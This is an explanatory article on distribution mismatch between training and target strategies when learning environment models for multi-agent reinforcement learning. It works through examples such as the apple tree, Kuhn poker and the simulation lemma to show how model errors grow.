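# Distribution mismatch between training strategies and target strategies when learning models of multi-agent environments

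## What are environment models, behavioural strategies and target strategies?

An environment model is a learned function that predicts what happens next in an environment from the current situation and the agents' actions. Many papers call it a world model or a dynamics model. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how several agents can learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, fit such models to records of past play. They then use the models in place of the real environment to estimate how well given strategies would do or to search for better ones.

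The strategies that agents followed when the records were made determine which situations appear in the records and how often. The strategies under which the model later has to be accurate may lead to quite different situations. This difference is the distribution mismatch between training strategies and target strategies. A model can therefore predict almost perfectly on play that resembles its training data and still make serious errors on the play that somebody wants to analyse. Single-agent learning has the same problem, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline Equilibrium Finding* that games are more sensitive to it because at least two players act against each other.

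### Markov games

The usual formal setting is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule and a reward for each player. At each step, every player i chooses an action aᵢ, and these choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the players take joint action a in state s. Each player i then receives a reward rᵢ(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action, not on anything earlier. A player's payoff is the total of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the game. Some versions give later rewards less weight.

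*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) studies two-player games with a fixed number of steps, in which one player tries to maximise the total reward and the other tries to minimise it. In many games, the players cannot see the whole state. Each receives only an observation, such as its own hand of cards, and must choose based on what it has observed and done so far. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) uses a bargaining game of this kind, in which two players divide a pool of items and each knows only its own valuation of them.

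### How an environment model learns, and why people want one

The training data are recorded transitions. Each transition (s, a, r, s′) lists a state, the joint action the players took there, the rewards that followed and the next state. Fitting a model to them is ordinary supervised learning, with (s, a) as the input and (r, s′) as the correct output. The model starts with arbitrary parameters. It makes predictions for a batch of transitions, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error. Li and colleagues measure this error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Their network also predicts which actions will be legal next and whether the game has ended. Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, study games on a grid, where predicting an observation means classifying what each visible cell will contain,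 so they use a classification loss. Because their model receives observations instead of full states, they also give it a memory.

The model takes the actions of all the players as inputs. If the state is fully visible, the correct output for a given input is therefore the same whichever strategies produced the data, and one model can serve every player. Li and colleagues give this reason for sharing a model, noting that methods designed for a single agent would require training a new model for each strategy that the opponents might adopt.

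Such a model is useful mainly because it is hard to collect enough data from real play. Algorithms that solve large games rely on simulators for millions or even billions of recorded episodes. A programmer can write a poker simulator straight from the rules. Li and colleagues point out that football and table tennis are much harder to simulate, because play depends on physics, conditions such as wind, and what human bodies can do. In such games, a learned model can replace the missing simulator.

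Planning, which means using an environment model to produce or improve a strategy, can also help an agent learn more from a limited amount of real play. An agent can plan in the background, by training on episodes that the model generates, or when it chooses an action, by comparing the outcomes that the model predicts for each option. Smith and Wellman tested background planning in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples in a shared orchard and earn one point per apple. They trained one learner only on real play and another on model-generated play followed by the same amount of real play. The learner trained only on real play reached an average return of 23.0, and the other reached 31.2. Smith and Wellman warn that how much planning helps depends on the game, the model and the co-players (the other agents in the environment).

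### The same rules can produce different data

A strategy gives the probability of each action in each situation that a player may face. A strategy profile is one strategy for every player. The behavioural strategy, written σ, is the profile that generated the training data. The target strategy, written σ*, is the profile under which the model has to be accurate. Both terms are singular, although each covers all the players. Game theorists also use "behavioural strategy" in a different sense, for any strategy that randomises separately at each decision.

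The reach probability η(s, a) connects a profile to the data. It is the probability that players following the profile reach state s and take joint action a there. It is calculated forward from the start of the game. At each step, the probability of being in a state is multiplied by the probability that the players choose a given joint action there, and the transition rule then turns the results into probabilities for the next states.

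In an example game much smaller than Harvest, two pickers share one apple tree for two days. On the first day, each either waits or picks. If both wait, the tree is full on the second day; otherwise it is bare. On the second day both pick, and the game ends. The rewards can be anything, because the calculation does not use them.

In a hasty profile, each player independently picks on the first day with probability 0.9, while in a patient profile each independently waits with probability 0.9. The chance that both wait, leaving a full tree the next day, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the hasty profile and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the patient one.

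| State and joint action | η, hasty profile | η, patient profile |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: both wait | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Day 1: only the first player waits | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Day 1: only the second player waits | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Day 1: both pick | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Day 2: full tree, both pick | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Day 2: bare tree, both pick | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The tree follows the same rules in both columns, but 10,000 episodes would contain about 100 examples of picking from a full tree under hasty play and about 8,100 under patient play.

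In the example, if the second player always picks on the first day, the probability of a full tree is zero, and the first player cannot raise it by waiting, even if it wants to explore that outcome. An agent acting alone cannot be blocked in this way. Smith and Wellman note more generally that in a multi-agent setting other agents may prevent some transitions from ever occurring.

Nguyen and Wellman write reach probability as μ, while Cui and Du write it as d and compute it separately for each time step. Smith and Wellman use "strategic diversity" to mean a strategy's whole distribution of reach probabilities over state-action pairs, not a score for how varied its play is.

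### Best response, Nash equilibrium and regret

Researchers usually model a game to find good strategies for it, and how good a strategy is depends on what the co-players do. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against fixed strategies of its co-players. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by a unilateral deviation, which is when one player changes strategy while the rest keep theirs.

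The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) illustrates these ideas with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people each choose a concert. They want to go together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player: Bach | Column player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

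If either player chooses Bach, the other's best response is also Bach, which gives the row player 3 instead of 0 and the column player 2 instead of 0. Both going to Bach is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises, choosing the concert it prefers with probability 3/5.

Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. For player i it is the most that the player could gain by deviating alone:

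Regretᵢ(σ) = max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone else. If the row player goes to Bach and the column player to Stravinsky, both get 0. Either could get 2 by joining the other, so each has a regret of 2. If both instead toss a fair coin to choose, each expects 1.25. Either could raise this to 1.5 by always going to its favourite concert, so each has a regret of 0.25.

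*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* defines a profile's regret as the largest regret of any player, whereas Smith and Wellman, as well as Li and colleagues, add up the regrets of all the players. The mismatched concert-goers' profile has a regret of 2 using the maximum and 4 using the sum. Here, a profile's regret means the sum. Both measures are zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

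These definitions also apply to Markov games, where the payoff is the expected total reward. A planner that uses an environment model estimates this payoff from predicted states and rewards. Errors in the model therefore cause errors in its regret estimates, and a strategy profile can be an equilibrium in the model but not in the real game.

### What the target may be

In the easiest case, the target is one known profile. For instance, someone may have two finished bargaining programs and want to predict how they would fare against each other. If they can run those programs in the real environment, the right training data are records of the programs playing each other.

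More often the target is an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. Li and colleagues define their task as finding an equilibrium σ* of the underlying game from a fixed dataset generated by an unknown behavioural strategy. Their example is a table tennis player who can prepare for a new opponent only by watching that opponent's matches against other people. In *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, the published version of their paper, Smith and Wellman (2024) say that the target is defined at test time and is generally unknown at the outset, because finding it is the purpose of the analysis. The researcher therefore needs the model to find the target, but has to know the target to decide which data the model should have.

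When searching for an equilibrium, the planner also evaluates many other profiles. To confirm that both concert-goers choosing Bach is an equilibrium, it has to know what payoff each would get by going to Stravinsky alone. An algorithm that computes best responses constantly tries such deviations, so the model has to be accurate for them even though no player would choose them in the end. The target is then a set of profiles. Cui and Du, for example, consider an equilibrium together with every unilateral deviation from it.

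### Two demands on the data

Smith and Wellman begin from an ideal in which the training data contain every possible transition. This is rarely feasible, so in practice the data come from play of σ while the test of the model is its performance under σ*. Write ℓ(s, a) for the model's average error when it predicts what follows state s and joint action a. Up to a constant factor for the length of an episode, the two quantities are:

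error under the behavioural strategy = sum over (s, a) of η(s, a) under σ × ℓ(s, a)

error under the target strategy = sum over (s, a) of η(s, a) under σ* × ℓ(s, a)

Both lines use the same errors ℓ and differ only in the weights. For example, a model of the apple tree might always be wrong about picking from a full tree and right about everything else. It would get 1% of its second-day predictions wrong when the pickers are hasty and 81% wrong when they are patient.

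Smith and Wellman derive two requirements from this set-up, coverage and closeness. Coverage requires that the behavioural strategy has a positive probability of reaching every state-action pair that the target strategy reaches. Closeness requires that the two strategies reach state-action pairs with similar probabilities, by whatever measure of similarity one chooses.

If σ is hasty play and σ* is patient play, coverage holds because every entry in the hasty column of the apple-tree table is above zero. Closeness does not hold. If one of the hasty pickers never waited, coverage would fail too.

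Whether coverage holds can also depend on the definition. Cui and Du require a pair to have positive probability under the strategy that generated the data, while Nguyen and Wellman require the pair to occur in the dataset. In 50 episodes of hasty play, there is roughly a 60% chance that no full tree appears. If none does, picking from a full tree is covered under the first definition but not the second.

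## Why can a model trained under one strategy fail under another?

The most obvious cause of failure is missing data. If nobody in the data ever picks from a full apple tree, the model cannot learn from it what happens when somebody does. But a model can also be wrong about situations that appear thousands of times in its data if its inputs leave out something that affects the outcome, such as another player's action or a hidden card. Planning then tends to enlarge the model's errors.

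### Co-players can keep transitions out of the data

Training reduces the model's average error over the recorded transitions. A state-action pair that never occurs in them does not affect that average, so training does not directly correct the model's prediction for it. If a planner queries a neural network about such a pair, the network still produces an output, based on the patterns it fitted to other pairs. The planner cannot distinguish this output from a well-supported prediction without a separate measure of uncertainty.

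Single-agent learning has such gaps too. Smith and Wellman cite studies that trace prediction errors to a shortage of data on the transition being predicted, and others that use the model's uncertainty to guide an agent's exploration. In a game, exploration by one agent may not be enough, as the apple tree showed. Li and colleagues write the probability of reaching any point in a game as a product, with one factor for each player and one for chance. Each player controls only its own factor, so if a co-player's factor is zero, only a change in that co-player's strategy can supply the missing data. The problem gets worse as more players have to cooperate. If ten pickers shared the tree and each waited with probability 0.5, a full tree would appear about once in 1,024 episodes. Transitions that are rare but present in the data cause a milder problem, because they carry little weight in the average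 error.

### The model can absorb the co-players' behaviour

The true rule P(s′ | s, a) takes the joint action as an input. Suppose that a model for player i receives only that player's own action. The best it can then learn is an average of the true rule over what the co-players do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = sum over a₋ᵢ of σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the co-players' actions, and σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that they choose those actions in state s. The rule that the model learns now includes the co-players' strategies, so it changes when those strategies change. *MAT-Agent* (2025), a paper on multi-agent training optimisation, gives the same average and notes that one agent's environment is stationary only while the other agents keep their strategies fixed.

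The resulting error can be large. In an invented example, two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Driver A either goes or waits, and driver B either goes or yields. They collide if both go. In the training data, B yields 90% of the time, so the model learns to predict a 10% chance of collision when A goes. Under the target strategy, B yields only 30% of the time, so the true chance is 70%, but the model still predicts 10%.

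The data already contain many examples of A going and of A waiting, and they cover every joint action, since B sometimes goes. A million more encounters would only bring the estimate closer to 10%. The error also reverses A's best choice. If crossing first is worth 1, waiting 0 and a collision −5, going is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 under the model, so a planner would have A go. The true value of going is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−5) = −3.2.

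Researchers in multi-agent learning usually call this problem non-stationarity, and they are mainly concerned with co-players that keep changing while an agent learns. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) points out that an agent then cannot simply reuse its stored experience, because the same state and action lead to different outcomes once other agents have updated their strategies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) adds that the guarantees proved for single-agent algorithms no longer hold. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still treats non-stationarity as the fundamental difference between multi-agent and single-agent learning. An environment model trained on a fixed dataset has the same problem even if the co-players change only once, after the data is recorded and before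 the model is used.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described an earlier version of this problem in the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, the policy variables, random shocks and a set of parameters. Economists estimated the parameters from past data and held them fixed when simulating new policies. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise the decision rules of households and firms, which depend on what those households and firms expect. A new policy changes their expectations, which changes their decision rules and therefore the parameters.

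One of his targets was the supposed long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Past data showed the two moving in opposite directions, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once firms came to expect the higher inflation, they would change their hiring decisions and the old relationship would break down.

Lucas distinguished this from ordinary estimation error. Even a perfect estimate of the old structure would be wrong after the policy change, because the change would alter the structure itself. He therefore held that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could evaluate new policies. Forecasters also kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, which improved their forecasts but did not make the simulations more reliable. The traffic example doesn't explain why driver B changed.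 In Lucas's argument, the co-players change because somebody acts on the model's advice, so using an accurate model can make it inaccurate.

### Hidden information changes what an observation implies

Adding the co-players' actions to the inputs is not enough if those actions depend on information the model does not receive. The effect is easy to calculate in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game that Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. A player may check or bet one more chip. If one player bets, the other can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

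Consider a player who holds the Queen and faces a bet. The opponent has the Jack or the King, and before the bet each is equally likely. Let b be the opponent's rate of betting with the Jack divided by its rate of betting with the King. By Bayes' rule:

P(opponent has the King | bet) = 1 / (1 + b)

If the opponent bets at random, b is 1 and the probability is 0.5. At equilibrium, after the first player checks, the second player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in three, so b is 1/3 and the probability is 0.75. An opening bet gives the same probability at equilibrium, because a first player who ever opens with a bet does so three times as often with the King as with the Jack.

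A player with the Queen who calls wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, while folding always loses one. If p is the probability that the opponent has the King, calling is worth 2 − 4p. Under a model trained on random play, this value is 0, so a planner using the model would always call. At equilibrium, calling is worth −1, the same as folding. Always calling therefore loses nothing extra against an opponent who keeps bluffing at the equilibrium rate, but an opponent who noticed could stop bluffing, and the player would then lose two chips on every call.

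Random play covers every deal and every sequence of bets, and the model receives both players' actions, including the bet, as inputs. It still fails because how much the bet reveals about the card depends on the opponent's strategy.

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a single-agent version of this failure. In their example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent sees which bear it has met, but its model predicts the reward only from the sequence of actions. If the data come from an agent that hugs 95% of teddy bears and 5% of grizzlies, the model learns this average reward for "visit the forest, then hug":

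(0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5)) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.925

An agent that hugged every bear would actually average 0.25. The best strategy in the forest is to hug only teddy bears, which earns 0.5 on average. If the agent could instead stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, it should do so, but a planner using the model would send it to the forest.

In statistical terms, the bear is a confounder because it influences both the action and the reward but is hidden from the model. Rezende and colleagues stress that, in general, neither more data nor a more flexible model removes the error. They note that the bias disappears if the agent gathers its data without regard to the bear, although this would take an enormous amount of data in a complex environment. Kuhn poker shows why this remedy is not enough in games. Random betting produces this kind of data, but it leads to the answer 0.5, which is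 right for an opponent who ignores its card and wrong for the target opponent, whose play depends on its card.

### What better inputs can fix

Lowe and colleagues observe that the environment is stationary once an agent knows everyone's actions. A traffic model with both drivers' actions as inputs learns that A crosses safely when B yields and crashes when B goes. A planner then weights these outcomes by B's target strategy and gets the correct 70%. For Kuhn poker, the model also needs both cards as inputs to learn that a King beats a Queen, which is true under every strategy. The planner can then calculate the chance of a King from the target strategy.

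| Cause of failure | Remains when the data cover every input? | Joint action as an input | Joint action and full state as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing transitions | No | Does not help | Does not help |
| Co-players' actions absent from the inputs | Yes | Cures it if nothing relevant is hidden | Cures it |
| Hidden information | Yes | Does not help | Cures it |

These fixes require a record of what the other players did and could see. Smith and Wellman trained their models on the observations of all the players, and they list this requirement as a limitation. In Kuhn poker, such data would reveal both hands. In Harvest, each player sees only a 10 × 10 window of the orchard, so even the combined observations would omit anything outside both windows.

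Richer inputs also make gaps in the data more likely. Suppose driver B had yielded every time in the data. A model with only A's action as input would confidently predict no collisions. A model with both actions as inputs would have no data on what happens when both drivers go. The second model is no more accurate, but its problem is a specific gap that new data could fill. Kuhn poker has a similar gap. In one of its equilibria, the first player never opens with a bet, so data from that equilibrium contain no examples of the second player responding to an opening bet.

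A model may not need the full state. Rezende and colleagues propose giving it a variable that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, such as an intermediate output of its policy network. Once the model has this variable, the action carries no further information about what the agent saw. Their formula requires every action to have a positive probability given the variable, so a coverage condition still applies. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that they left robustness to changes other than a new policy for future work. The method also requires access to the agent's inner workings, which researchers have if they built all the players but not if they only have recordings of strangers' games.

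### Errors compound over a rollout

To estimate the payoff of a strategy profile, a planner usually runs a rollout, which is a series of predictions. The model predicts the next state, the players use their strategies to choose actions in that state, and the model predicts the following state from its previous prediction and those actions. Ordinary training instead scores predictions made from recorded states.

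Suppose each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that a rollout of 100 steps contains no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. Smith and Wellman used versions of Harvest with episodes of both lengths. Some mistakes will not affect the payoff, so these figures may overstate the problem. But a mistake can also give the model an input that real play would never produce, which makes the next prediction more likely to be wrong.

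Smith and Wellman saw this in their own planner, whose returns in the model increasingly differed from its returns in the real game. They attribute the gap to accumulated errors that made the rollouts diverge from real states. They also tried replacing real payoffs with payoffs from rollouts. The Euclidean distance between the estimated and true payoff tables was generally more than 100, and in several cases more than 1,000. They concluded that the models were not yet accurate enough to replace real payoffs, especially in long games. The planner that trained in the same kind of model still beat its rival in the real game, but it had later trained on real play, and compounding error is most dangerous without that correction.

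Training can prepare a model for its own mistakes to some extent. Smith and Wellman first give the model true observations at every step, then gradually replace them with its previous predictions, until after a million updates it works entirely from its own output. The actions are still the recorded ones throughout, so the model learns to recover from mistakes along paths that the behavioural strategy took, and a target strategy may take different paths. Smith and Wellman also cite a single-agent study in which planning over short rollouts was no better than training repeatedly on stored real experience, while medium-length rollouts helped even with an imperfect model.

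### Planning favours the model's mistakes

A planner that searches for a strategy by picking the option with the highest predicted payoff favours options that the model overestimates. Suppose that ten options are all worth 0, and that the model independently rates each one either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The planner will therefore almost always choose an option with a predicted payoff of 1 and receive 0, even though the model's errors average out to zero. The prediction for a single option chosen in advance would not have this bias.

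Search can therefore create a mismatch itself. Model errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, and a strategy that looks good because of such an error leads play into those situations. In the forest example, the planner likewise gives up a guaranteed 0.6 for an option whose value the model overestimates. When the planner searches for an equilibrium, it may reject a true one if the model overestimates the payoff of a unilateral deviation, or accept a profile from which a player could profitably deviate if the model underestimates that payoff.

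Some of the clearest evidence from games involves learned models of co-players. A planner needs the co-players' target strategy as well as an environment model, but often has only recordings of their play. The usual shortcut is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's recorded action in each situation. The clone then stands in for the player. This can introduce errors, which Smith and Wellman avoid by querying the actual strategies that their own algorithm produced.

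*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested the shortcut in a setting where the learner could train in the real game but had only recordings of the real opponent. In the paper's maze, two players race to squares with different rewards. Whoever arrives first takes the reward, and the other player loses the same amount. The learner can head for squares worth 1, 16 or 256, and the opponent for squares worth 4 or 64. The more valuable squares are farther away.

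If the real opponent sees the learner heading for 256, it goes to 64 and gets there first. If it sees the learner heading for 16, it gets to 4 first. Otherwise it stays where it is. In the recordings, the learner's side always headed for 256, so the opponent always went to 64. The clone therefore went to 64 whatever the learner did. The best plan against this clone was to collect the 16, which scored 16 in training but −4 against the real opponent. The learner could have safely scored 1 instead. Wu and colleagues say that the method exploited "fake weaknesses" of the opponent.

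The recordings caused the failure, since cloning itself can work. In a second version of the maze, the opponent actually went to 64 every time, and the recordings included games where the learner's side headed for 16. The clone was then correct, and the learner scored 16 in both training and the test.

Wu and colleagues also proved that in any two-player game with full visibility, the learner's predicted and true payoffs agree for every reward function if and only if the clone matches the real opponent in every state that the learner and opponent can reach together. Accuracy on the recorded states is not enough, because a change in the learner's strategy can change which states the two players reach.

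The larger experiments had mixed results. In a chase game, training against a clone did worse with every dataset than self-play, which didn't use the recordings. When the learner controlled the pursuers, it averaged 21.3 after cloning from ten games against a random player and 27.8 after cloning from 100 games against a well-trained one. Self-play averaged 29.7, and training against the real opponent averaged 34.3. In a contest between simulated humanoids, however, cloning beat self-play against three of four opponents. In Google Football, a simulated football game, performance dropped sharply when the real opponent replaced the clone.

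Clones also suffer from compounding error. In *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation methods, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how one wrong action can take a cloned strategy into a situation absent from its training data, where it is likely to choose badly again and drift further away. They add that plentiful demonstrations can reduce the problem but are costly to collect. Wu and colleagues could train in the real game. If the environment model is learned too, a mistake by the clone can lead to a state absent from the environment model's training data, and a wrong prediction by the environment model can likewise put the clone in a situation it wasn't trained on.

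## How does the error grow as the target strategy moves away from the training data?

When the training data cover every state-action pair that the target strategy reaches, the simulation lemma bounds the error in the model's payoff estimates. The bound grows in proportion to the density ratio C, the largest factor by which the target strategy reaches any state-action pair more often than the behavioural strategy that generated the data does.

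### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 in work on exploration (Lobel and Parr, 2024, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*). Suppose a game has H steps, a player's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the planner already knows the rewards, so the model can be wrong only about the next state. The total variation distance measures this error for each state-action pair. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real transition rule give to the same set of next states. If the apple tree will be full tomorrow with probability 0.8 and the model predicts 0.7, the distance is 0.1.

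The proof turns a rollout into real play one transition at a time. Compare two episodes that are part real and part predicted. In both, the first t − 1 transitions are real and every transition after the t-th comes from the model. The t-th transition is real in one episode and predicted in the other. Up to that point both are real play, so the players reach each state-action pair with the target strategy's own reach probability. If the distance at that pair is d, the two next states can be made to agree in all but a fraction d of cases. When they disagree, only the rewards of the remaining H − t steps can differ, by at most H − t in total. Adding up all the replacements gives:

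|predicted value − true value| ≤ sum over t of (H − t) × (expected distance at step t under the target strategy)

Suppose a game has 20 steps and the expected distance is 0.001 at every step. The number of steps remaining after each step adds up to 19 + 18 + … + 0 = 190, so the predicted value is off by at most 0.19 out of a possible 20. For a 40-step game, the bound is 0.78, about four times as high. If the model also had to predict rewards and missed each by 0.001, the 20-step bound would rise by only 0.02. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon and that reward errors are less severe.

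The expected distance of 0.001 has to hold under the target strategy, but the model's trainer can measure it only under the behavioural strategy. The density ratio is at most C, so no pair is more than C times as likely under the target strategy as under the behavioural one, and the expected distance can grow by a factor of at most C. The ceiling stays at 0.19 when C = 1 but rises to 9.5 when C = 50, which is nearly half the maximum a player could earn.

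The error can be this large, as an invented game shows. The players' first joint action takes them to one of 20 rooms, where they stay and earn 1 per step. The model is right about the last room but wrong once about each of the other 19. At step k, for k from 1 to 19, it moves players in room k to a barren room that pays nothing. If the behavioural strategy visits each of these 19 rooms with probability 0.001, the expected distance is 0.001 at each of those steps, and the model undervalues the strategy by 0.19. A target strategy that visits each of them with probability 0.05 earns 20 in reality but 10.5 in the model.

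The bound is lower if the errors are small everywhere, not just on average. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof counts probability the model has already misplaced as if it could be misplaced again. By tracking how much the predicted and real state distributions still overlap, they derive the tightest possible bound for a model whose error is below a fixed limit at every state-action pair. With a limit of 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound is about 7.2 instead of 9.5. It does not apply to the game of 20 rooms, because the model there is completely wrong wherever it errs.

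In equilibrium search, the bound on value error applies several times. Lobel and Parr show that a single agent who follows the best strategy in the model loses at most twice the value error. By the same reasoning, if no player can gain by deviating in the model and every value is within 0.19 of the truth, no player can gain more than 0.38 by deviating in the real game, so the summed regret of two players is at most 0.76. These limits require the values of the deviations to be within 0.19 of the truth too, and each deviation has its own density ratio.

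### More players, larger ratios

Each player contributes one factor to the reach probability and therefore one to the density ratio. If four players each triple the probability of an action, their joint action becomes 3⁴ = 81 times as likely at a single step. In the 20-step game, C = 81 would put the ceiling on the error at 15.4. A fifth player who did the same would raise the ratio to 243. Once C exceeds about 105, the ceiling is above 20 and gives no information, because no value can be off by more than 20.

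Small changes by individual players also multiply. If ten players each make an action 10% more likely, the joint action becomes 2.6 times as likely. Changes at successive steps can multiply too, although less so when many paths lead to the same state. This growth matters less in games with low interaction rank, where the outcome splits into parts that each depend on only a few players.

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how much data is enough to find an equilibrium. They use the largest value, over all unilateral deviations, of a ratio over the two players' joint actions. The amount of data their algorithm needs grows in proportion to a slightly reduced version of this ratio.

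But C depends only on the two strategies, regardless of where the model is wrong. In the apple-tree example, moving from hasty to patient play gives a C of 81. The error rate rises 81-fold for the model that is wrong only about full trees, but a model that is wrong only about picking from a bare tree would improve, from 99% wrong second-day predictions to 19%. The ceiling on the error rises by the same factor for both. The ceiling also counts every wrong next state as the worst possible mistake, though the predicted state may be worth just as much as the real one. A large C is therefore a reason to check a model, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates are bad.

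Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) address the second problem in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* by replacing the number of steps left with a measure of how sharply value changes between nearby states. Small errors in position, for instance, then add little to the bound if nearby positions have similar values. The bound still contains the density ratio. They call this ratio the critical bottleneck because the guarantee fails for any strategy that leaves the states covered by the training data.

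### Limited models sacrifice rare situations

Smith and Wellman's closeness condition requires more than a finite C. They argue that the learning objective becomes more accurate as the two distributions become more alike. One reason is that a model may be too simple to fit every situation, so training has to trade accuracy in some situations for accuracy in others.

In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby. Suppose that an apple regrows with probability 0.9 in a full patch and 0.1 in a stripped one, and that the model can learn only a single number for both. Careful players produced the data, and 99% of the recorded patches are full. To minimise its average squared error, the model predicts 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. The target players are greedy, so 90% of the patches they meet are stripped. The model's squared error, measured against the true probabilities,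 is then:

0.1 × (0.9 − 0.892)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.892)² ≈ 0.56

A model trained on careful players predicts 0.892 and has an error of 0.006 on their patches. The greedy target strategy makes stripped patches 90 times as common, and the model's error grows by a factor of 89. More data from careful players would not help, since 0.892 is already the best single prediction for their patches. If the model were trained on the greedy players' mix of patches, it would predict 0.18 and have an error of about 0.06.

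Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification amplification and prove that ordinary least-squares training cannot avoid it in general, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a choice between two predictors. Suppose, for example, that the first is off by 0.04 everywhere, for a squared error of 0.0016. The second is perfect on 99% of the training data and off by 0.39 on the remaining 1%, for an average squared error of 0.0015. Least squares selects the second. If the target strategy visits only that 1%, the second predictor's squared error rises to 0.15, while the first's would still be 0.0016.

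Amortila and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids the amplification without knowing the target. It compares each candidate predictor with every other, counting only the data points where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, and chooses the candidate whose worst comparison is best. Small advantages across a large, easy region therefore don't affect the choice. The error that remains with unlimited data doesn't depend on C, provided that one of the available predictors is nearly right everywhere. No single number is nearly right about both kinds of apple patch, so the guarantee would be of little use in that example.

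### Rare situations are also learned from fewer examples

A model with a separate regrowth probability for each kind of patch has no such trade-off, but it still has to estimate both probabilities. About 100 of 10,000 transitions from careful play involve stripped patches, compared with 9,000 if the greedy players had generated the data. The typical error in the estimated regrowth probability for stripped patches is about 0.03 with 100 examples and 0.003 with 9,000. Amortila and colleagues describe the general effect as dividing the sample size by C, which here would leave 10,000 / 90 ≈ 111 useful transitions.

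This problem shrinks with more data. A million transitions from careful play would include 10,000 stripped patches, more than the 9,000 in the smaller dataset of greedy play.

The training distribution closest to the target is not quite the best one. Under the greedy players' mix of 10% full and 90% stripped patches, the expected squared error from 10,000 transitions is 0.000018 if the training data have the same mix. With 25% full patches it would be 0.0000144, a fifth lower, because the first few hundred examples of a situation improve its estimate much more than the last few hundred. If outcomes are equally noisy in every situation, as they are here, the best share of the training data for each situation is proportional to the square root of its probability under the target strategy. Noisier situations should get a larger share. Choosing the closer distribution is therefore a good rule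 when the alternative is a 99:1 mix, but an exact match is not worth extra effort.

### The noisy TV argument

Smith and Wellman support closeness with an analogy to the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck in front of a television showing static because every frame is new. They argue that an environment model trained almost entirely on unimportant transitions like these may never learn the rare important ones, because the unimportant ones dominate the learning signal.

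The original problem is about which data an agent collects. Whether static also harms learning from a fixed dataset depends on the model. If the model has separate parameters for each situation, static can only slow down learning about the other situations. Suppose that each training update removes a tenth of a prediction's error, multiplied by the situation's share of the data. A situation with a 90% share needs about 49 updates to lose 99% of its initial error, and one with a 1% share needs about 4,600. The model does learn the rare situation eventually, but someone who watches only the average loss might well stop training too early, because the average flattens out long before that.

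"Never" is possible when situations compete for the same parameters, as they did in the orchard with its single number. Dann and colleagues describe an environment where a television shows static in the background while everything else behaves predictably. The model class is too limited to represent both, so ordinary training may distort the predictable part to fit the static a little better. A model that ignored the screen would predict the next frame poorly but give the right value for every strategy.

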